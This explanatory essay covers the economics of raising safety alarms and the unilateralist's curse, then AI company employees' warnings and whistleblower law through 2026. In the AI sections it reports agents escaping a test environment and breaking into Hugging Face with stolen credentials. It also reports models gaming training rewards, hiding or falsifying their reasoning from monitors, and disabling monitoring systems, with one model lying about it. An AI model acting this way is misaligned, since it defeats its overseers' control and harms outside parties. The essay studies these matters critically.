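Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the harm it would do, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it wastes money only if there was no danger. Stopping is therefore better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

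This assumes that stopping would prevent the whole harm.

The metallurgist whose samples of a tank's weld cracked in the cold could ask the company either to wait a week and test a full-size weld or to scrap the tank. Suppose a burst tank would do $100 million of harm, including a dollar value for the lives lost.

| Request | Cost if the weld is sound | Worth doing if the chance of a burst is above |
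|---|---|---|
| Wait a week and test | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Scrap the tank | $20 million | 17% |

If she estimates from her samples that the tank has a 5% chance of bursting, filling it has an expected loss of $5 million and scrapping it has an expected loss of $19 million. Waiting for the test costs about $100,000, provided that the test would reveal a bad weld. She should ask for the test, and ask the company to scrap the tank only if the result raises the chance of a burst above 17%.

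Delaying the *Challenger* launch would have been cheap. Statisticians estimated that waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 11 percentage points, so the delay would have been worthwhile if it cost less than 11% of the value of the shuttle and seven lives.

A low threshold also means that most justified warnings will be mistaken. If a company stops for a week whenever the chance of a burst is 1 in 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Someone with a long record of false alarms may have been right to raise each of them. But their colleagues may stop listening, and *C* should account for that.

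### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even if everybody means well. Suppose several scientists know how to make a dangerous virus, and any of them could publish the method. Each decides for themselves whether publishing would do more good than harm. The most optimistic one publishes, whatever the others think. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

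If *N* people can each act alone, and each has an independent chance *e* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, then:

P(someone acts wrongly) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Requiring everyone's consent almost eliminates that mistake but creates the opposite one. One person who misjudges a good proposal can now block it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse with the sign reversed, and mention vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. For ten people who each err 10% of the time in either direction, the figures are:

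| Rule | Chance of taking a harmful action | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can act | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Requiring unanimity makes sense for firing a nuclear torpedo, because a wrong launch is much worse than a wrong refusal. It is harder to justify for approving drugs. If any one of three reviewers can hold up a drug, as at the FDA in 1960, and each independently makes a mistaken objection to 10% of good applications, together they would hold up about 27% of them.

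A majority vote performs well in the table and in the simulations by Bostrom and colleagues. They also suggest sharing evidence before anyone acts, or deferring to an institution that already has the authority to decide. Their general advice, which they call the principle of conformity, is that people in this position should become less willing to act alone.

### When everyone leans towards silence

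The 65% figure assumes that people err independently and that nothing discourages them from acting. Employees who might report a danger are in a different position, because the same employer can punish all of them.

Suppose that each of ten engineers has a 10% chance of raising the alarm over a safe design, and a 50% chance of recognising and reporting a dangerous one. Then suppose that fear keeps them quiet nine times out of ten:

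| Pressure | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that someone reports a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99.9% |
| Each engineer is silenced separately | 10% | 40% |
| Fear silences all ten at once | 6.5% | 10% |

The pressure prevents false alarms, but it also suppresses real warnings. When the same fear affects everyone, a real danger goes unreported nine times out of ten, so silence from ten engineers is hardly better evidence of safety than silence from one. Because there are fewer false alarms, a manager might still believe the pressure improves the quality of warnings.

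Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice would make things worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone. They also consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a fair vote might have included outsiders. They also concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but respond that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises the concession about history.

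Potential dissenters can apply the argument to themselves by asking why nobody else has acted. If colleagues have seen the same evidence and could speak safely but still disagree, that is a good reason to doubt the danger. If they are afraid or have not seen the data, their silence is a much weaker reason for doubt.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb began to worry that one explosion might heat the air enough to start a chain reaction and burn the whole atmosphere. An experiment to find out could have killed everyone, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. They found that ignition was at most extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

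AI Impacts reports that accounts of the calculation differ. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had exceeded about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that no such probability had ever existed and that ignition was "simply impossible".

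With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The stopping formula would justify a threshold that low only if giving up the bomb did as much harm as about 7,000 deaths. Compton feared a Nazi victory, so he presumably thought the harm would be far greater. His limit makes more sense if he was also counting the generations who would never be born.

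The fear was mistaken but reasonable. If it had been correct, the harm would have been total, and checking took a few physicists some time while the rest of the project continued. The false alarm did cause a small, lasting nuisance. One of the scientists complained that officials in Washington kept noticing the question in a document and sending it back to be answered again.

### The collider objections

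In 1999, press reports suggested that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate. They concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched. Theory made a dangerous strangelet very unlikely, and the Moon's survival under constant bombardment by cosmic rays provided some further evidence of safety. From the Moon's survival, the committee calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on the assumptions.

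Another team of physicists used the frequency of exploding stars to set an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe, which they called safe. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed, because with six billion people alive, that limit allowed for 120 expected deaths, and nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The true chance may well have been zero, since the figure was only an upper limit, but a limit offered as proof of safety has to be low enough to prove it. Kent proposed 1 in a quadrillion per year, and wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the acceptable risk well in advance.

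The Brookhaven committee called its limits "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of its paper, but in the final version it declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Critics later raised similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva that began colliding particles in 2009. Neither machine has destroyed anything, but that alone is weak evidence that the critics were unreasonable, since nobody would be left to record a catastrophe, so it is better to judge them by their arguments. Kent found a real gap in the case for safety, so his objection was reasonable even if the collider was harmless. A critic who kept predicting disaster without saying what was wrong with the evidence from cosmic rays was unreasonable, because physicists had already answered that fear.

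### Charles Camarda and the Orion heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule has a heat shield made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away to protect the crew. When the uncrewed Artemis I mission returned from the Moon in December 2022, chunks of charred Avcoat were missing. NASA traced the damage to gas that built up inside the material as the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and dipped again. The Avcoat was not porous enough to let the gas out, so it cracked.

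Workers had already fitted a nearly identical shield to the capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts. Replacing it would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months, according to CBS News' *As Artemis II heads back to Earth, crew stakes their lives*. NASA kept the shield and chose a return path with a shorter skip to expose it to less of the heating that had caused the trouble.

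Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, flew on the first shuttle mission after the *Columbia* disaster. NASA invited him to review its investigation in January 2026, and he afterwards wrote an open letter to the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, opposing the flight. His main technical objection, as Krishna (2026) describes it in *Artemis II's last test*, was that NASA had no validated model combining all the physics involved, so it did not truly understand the cause. He wanted more outside researchers to examine the work. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that he also objected to putting a crew on board before NASA had tried the new path without one.

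Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who reviewed the evidence, agreed that NASA's picture of the physics was incomplete. He supported the flight anyway because NASA had calculated that in the worst case, if a whole block of Avcoat came off, the capsule's carbon-fibre structure would hold and the crew would survive. Olivas had been free to see whatever he wanted and to have independent tests done, whereas Rodney Rocha could not get even a photograph of *Columbia*'s wing.

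Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who took no part in the investigation, put the chance of failure between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5. People could accept that range and still reach opposite decisions about flying. Under the stopping formula, flying at a risk of 1 in 50 is justified only if delay would do more than 1/49 as much harm as losing the crew and capsule, and at 1 in 5 the threshold rises to a quarter.

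Artemis II launched on 1 April and landed safely on 10 April. The safe landing is only weak evidence about Pope's range. Someone who had thought the true risk equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 50 should afterwards have lowered the chance of its being 1 in 5 from 50% to 45%, because even a flight that risky usually succeeds. The state of the shield is much better evidence. In October, NASA (2026) reported nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, as it had expected from its explanation of the damage.

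Events therefore did not bear out Camarda's warning, but it was reasonable. He was an expert, he identified a specific gap, and a reviewer who disagreed with his conclusion accepted that the gap was real. Isaacman had conceded before the landing that flying this way was "not the right way to do things long term", according to Live Science's *There's an issue with the Artemis II heat shield*, and NASA has changed the shield for later missions. Camarda's request for more outside review would have taken few resources. The separate uncrewed flight he also requested would have used up another rocket and delayed the crew, so it needed a higher probability of failure to justify it.

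### Tests, delays and second opinions

Asking for a test is usually the easiest act to defend, because it gives the people in charge better information and leaves the decision with them. But the test must be able to change that decision, and it must do less harm than the mistake it might prevent.

A delay is defensible if, as in Stanislav Petrov's case, the institution can still act later without losing much. But some delays do irreversible harm to people who are waiting, such as patients who need a new drug. Short delays can also add up to a cancellation. Setting a date for review, as Paul Berg's 1974 letter did, guards against this.

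Second opinions help most when they are independent. If two engineers each have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm and their errors are unrelated, both will raise one only 1% of the time. William LeMessurier and the experts he consulted about the Citicorp tower had only the methods of the 1970s, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

None of these acts carries the risk of the unilateralist's curse, because none settles the matter. The curse is a serious risk when one person or a small group can do something that others cannot easily undo, such as publishing a dangerous secret or dismissing a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Anyone considering such a step should first try to get a test, a delay or an independent review. If the people in charge refuse even a simple check on a danger that could cause irreversible harm, going to a regulator is much easier to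 defend, and it still leaves the final decision to someone else.

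## Employees of AI companies, 2023 to November 2026

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal authority to do this, but about 95% of the staff demanded his return, and he was back within five days. Since then, employees of OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, have resigned, signed open letters and spoken to reporters about the dangers of the systems they build. They have changed some of their employers' policies, but it is much less clear whether they have made any AI system safer.

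### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and later opened a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit's board controlled. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary but had no direct say in its governance. Formally, the directors could put caution ahead of profit.

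OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had misled them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that a second wanted to remove a third. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives. The directors disclosed almost none of this at the time, so employees, many of whom held equity in the company, had to choose between Altman and a decision that had not been explained to them. Most threatened to move to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key part in the dismissal, then supported Altman's return.

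An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

The directors complained about the chief executive's honesty rather than a particular dangerous system, so this was only partly a safety dispute. It still shows how formal authority can fail. Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide's approval on her own, but OpenAI's directors needed the consent of researchers who could leave and take most of the company's value with them. The researchers used that leverage to protect the chief executive, though some later used it to restrain him.

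### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. One was Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups. Albert Hirschman had argued that people leaving an institution can weaken protest within it, and these departures left fewer people inside OpenAI to complain.

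OpenAI dismissed two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million. After reporters published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take this equity from anyone, and it released most former employees from the promise.

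A contract like this discourages dissent even if no manager retaliates, and its effect stays hidden because the people who sign it can't complain about it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to speak, and reporters could show the public the contract itself. OpenAI could not deny having written the clause, though it could say it had never meant to enforce it. This is the best-documented success of any dissenter at an AI company. It did not make any system safer, but it let later critics leave without losing pay they had already earned.

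In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff criticise their employers openly. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. This last request was the hardest for a company to grant because it would have let employees decide when confidentiality no longer applied.

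### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees told senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints its report.

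In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the Times that it takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

Of the AI cases, this one most resembles Dan Applegate's memo about the DC-10's cargo door. The employees warned in writing of a specific weakness, managers put the schedule first, and the kind of failure they feared followed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than a live test because the designers already know what went wrong. But if monitors half as quick had been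 running in July, someone would probably have had time to stop the agents.

Later that month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly because of growing concern of this kind. The unauthorised actions alone might have forced the pauses. The pauses were also short. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had released.

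### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and set it up in 2021 as a more careful company. In early September 2026, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in posts on X that soon had more than 100 million views. He had spent three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the danger but felt they had to build it first because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

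Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because the work will happen anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to the Turkish translation of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

He had been at Anthropic for four months. Its equity vests after six, so he left with none, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, because he no longer stood to gain from making the company's product sound powerful, but it is not evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He therefore had no evidence comparable to Roger Boisjoly's blackened grease.

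Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. Financial Express later misattributed Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were.

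Hubinger's and Marks's support probably mattered more than another resignation would have. Anthropic could have portrayed Coxon as a newcomer who barely knew the company, but it could not have said the same of them. They also stayed at the company, much as the peers in Stanley Milgram's experiment stayed in the room after refusing to continue the shocks.

The political effects are uncertain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders had already called for regulation, so Coxon may have affected his timing more than his opinion. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the post united three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation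 after a decade of hearings had failed to do so. That would be a large effect for one post, and the July attack had also given the senators a strong reason to act.

Within a week of the resignation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman agreed with him. Both had also seen the July letter and the incidents, and nobody outside the companies can say which of the three persuaded them.

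### David Robinson's essay and a shelved model

In October, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In more than three years at the company, he had helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he knew its procedures better than most critics. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this becomes unacceptable once a single failure could be a disaster. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a catastrophe.

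OpenAI replied that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In late September, for example, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The decision probably cost OpenAI a good deal, but there is no public evidence that a dissenter was behind it. Employees ran the tests, and some may have argued hard from the results. A successful internal objection would look the same from outside. Robinson's objection still applies, because holding back a product after bad tests does not prevent accidents during training or testing, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

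### Political spending and state bills

Much of the staff's influence comes from their scarcity. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. Companies cannot build better models without such people, and rivals are eager to hire them. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli suggested that whistleblowers are more powerful when they are hard to replace, and few employees in any industry have been harder to replace than these researchers.

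OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

It is documented that OpenAI changed its positions, but not why. A spokesperson told Curi that the company had plenty of internal debate, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies. People close to the companies gave the less flattering explanation that executives had come to expect regulation and wanted to shape it. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which gives the employees' account some support because opponents have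 little reason to flatter the staff. But a White House official described the company as an incredible partner, so the administration does not have a single view.

### The dismissals of 1 October

OpenAI's newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can show that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two of the company's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve the chain of thought, and a third, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author. By the summer of 2026 they feared that new designs would let models do more of their thinking internally, which could make them more capable but harder to monitor.

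The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August he helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a director and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the July attack with Greenblatt's help. METR's report came out in late August. Coxon called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days after it came out.

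On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for a leak. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. About a week later, on 1 October, the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

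On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside auditors, to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express quoted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

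| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | Balesni believes it was for putting safety above the company's near-term interests |
| Confidential information | The inquiry found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described | They never gave any to outsiders, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing his proposal |
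| Signal | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Work with outside groups | Many staff do this, and OpenAI supports it | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself a problem | Managers gave it as the reason, but she opened one message by mistake and reported it |

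OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect its designs. If a technique makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, a leak could encourage rivals to copy it, and Pachocki said publicly that he feared such a race. Leo Szilard wanted secrecy for a similar reason. Anthropic also tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR.

But OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three disclosed, or to whom. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company gave him its reason only verbally and without details. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI claims to have found a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. So outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or used one as a pretext. Balesni said that part of him hoped the company had simply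 run a bad investigation while everyone was paranoid and short of sleep.

The dismissals could silence others even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid all such conversations. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell auditors, as Korbak has asked it to do. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal.

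### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the terms fall short of the promise.

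Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee who tells an assessor about a danger therefore can't be sure that the public will hear of it.

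Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and denies that such assessments are independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests on published terms that anyone can check. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI replies that assessors will see model versions, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

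The three researchers had asked for outside assessors in their letter, but they can't take much credit for the agreements. The day after the letter, OpenAI said it was already finalising the contracts. It also presents the agreements as part of a voluntary accord it signed at the White House in September. California had sued the company over the Hugging Face attack shortly before the announcement.

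### The unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted the companies to keep the models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

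The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the second is correct, developers are losing the evidence that Korbak and Balesni wanted to preserve.

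OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It also made a good objection to keeping powerful models in-house: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, so a ban on releases would not have prevented it.

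All the sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many worked at each company or what share of the staff agreed with them. Two dozen people could represent a majority of the relevant researchers or a small minority of two large workforces. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute but weak evidence of how many employees take each side. Neither company denied in its answer that the problem was real, which gives the report some support.

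By the next day, the report had not clearly led to any change in policy. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Farrell (2026) writes in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* that President Trump has called the threat to humanity a "hoax".

### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

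Critics mentioned by Financial Express call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. Others suspect that AI companies encourage talk of doom because it makes their products seem powerful.

The first criticism is largely right about the headline numbers. If Hubinger's 10% were correct, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so survival would barely count against his estimate. Well-informed people also disagree widely. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of AI at about 50%. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. These figures are personal judgments, and nobody has a method for measuring the true probability.

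Many of the employees' narrower claims can be tested, however. Whether OpenAI was monitoring its models properly was a factual question, which the July attack largely answered. Researchers can also check whether models recognise that they are being tested or turn off the systems that monitor them. According to The Hans India, OpenAI has disclosed two cases of models turning off such systems, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

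The size of the disagreement may also matter less than it seems. By the stopping formula, a pause is worthwhile at a 5% risk if the loss from pausing is less than one-nineteenth of the harm it would prevent. If the harm is human extinction, almost any pause is worthwhile, provided that it would prevent the extinction. But a company that pauses alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead, so the more important dispute is about whether a pause would work.

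### Why more employees don't leave or speak

Public attention gives employees some power, particularly when a company is selling shares or facing new laws. Almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to a poll cited in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. But the attention goes mainly to resignations. An employee can resign only once, and each new resignation is likely to attract less attention.

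Scarcity also has limits, because it gives the most protection to people a company needs for its next model. Safety researchers may be just as skilled, but a company in a hurry can more easily do without people whose work slows it down. The dismissals of 1 October fit this explanation, but they also fit OpenAI's account.

Equity discourages dissent even without a non-disparagement clause. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn, reports suggested a valuation close to $2 trillion. Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, and a warning that lowers the share price makes their vested shares worth less. On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time, though this was in trading before the market opened and may have had other causes. Equity can also make dissent easier, because someone who has already sold a few million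 dollars' worth can afford to be unemployed. Mills notes that the Google researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited for their shares to vest.

Confidentiality makes employees' warnings less convincing. Boisjoly could give the Rogers Commission his memos, and Fritz Hager could tell the Therac-25's engineers exactly what to type. Employees who believe an unreleased model is deceiving its monitors usually can't publish the logs that would prove it, so outsiders have to judge the warnings by the employees' reputations. The two employees who warned OpenAI before July were more persuasive because a newspaper saw their emails.

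Many employees also stay because they think whoever replaced them would be less careful. An individual can be right about this. Joseph Rotblat's departure did not slow the Manhattan Project, and a safety team that resigns may leave nobody to run the tests. Companies make the same argument about their rivals, and Marks gives it, along with commercial pressure, as a reason they keep building. But if every company continues because it thinks it is the most responsible, at most one can be right. The argument is also weaker if the companies slow down together, because none of them would give a rival the lead by holding back. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for this kind of slowdown across the whole field.

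## Legal protection and reporting channels for AI employees

AI employees who can't publish their evidence can still show it to someone with the power to act. Whether the law protects them depends on what they report, whom they tell and sometimes what their job is. Most whistleblower law covers reports of illegal acts, but a company can build a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 closes part of this gap. A broader federal bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

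### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. But it covers only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Laws for private companies generally protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A NASA engineer can therefore claim protection for a warning that could get an engineer at an AI company fired.

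Congress passed the main financial whistleblower laws after disasters, Sarbanes-Oxley after the collapse of Enron and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should not wait for a similar disaster in AI. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face and told a government agency. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee.

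### California's SB 53

*Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk. They also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

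Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training at Anthropic, might not have qualified. Other employees must rely on an older section of California's labour code, which protects people who report broken laws.

The law also sets a high threshold for the danger. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

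- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, so a similar fault in an AI model would fall far below this threshold.

The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists or outside experts.

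If the employee sues the company for retaliation, they must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the court's order.

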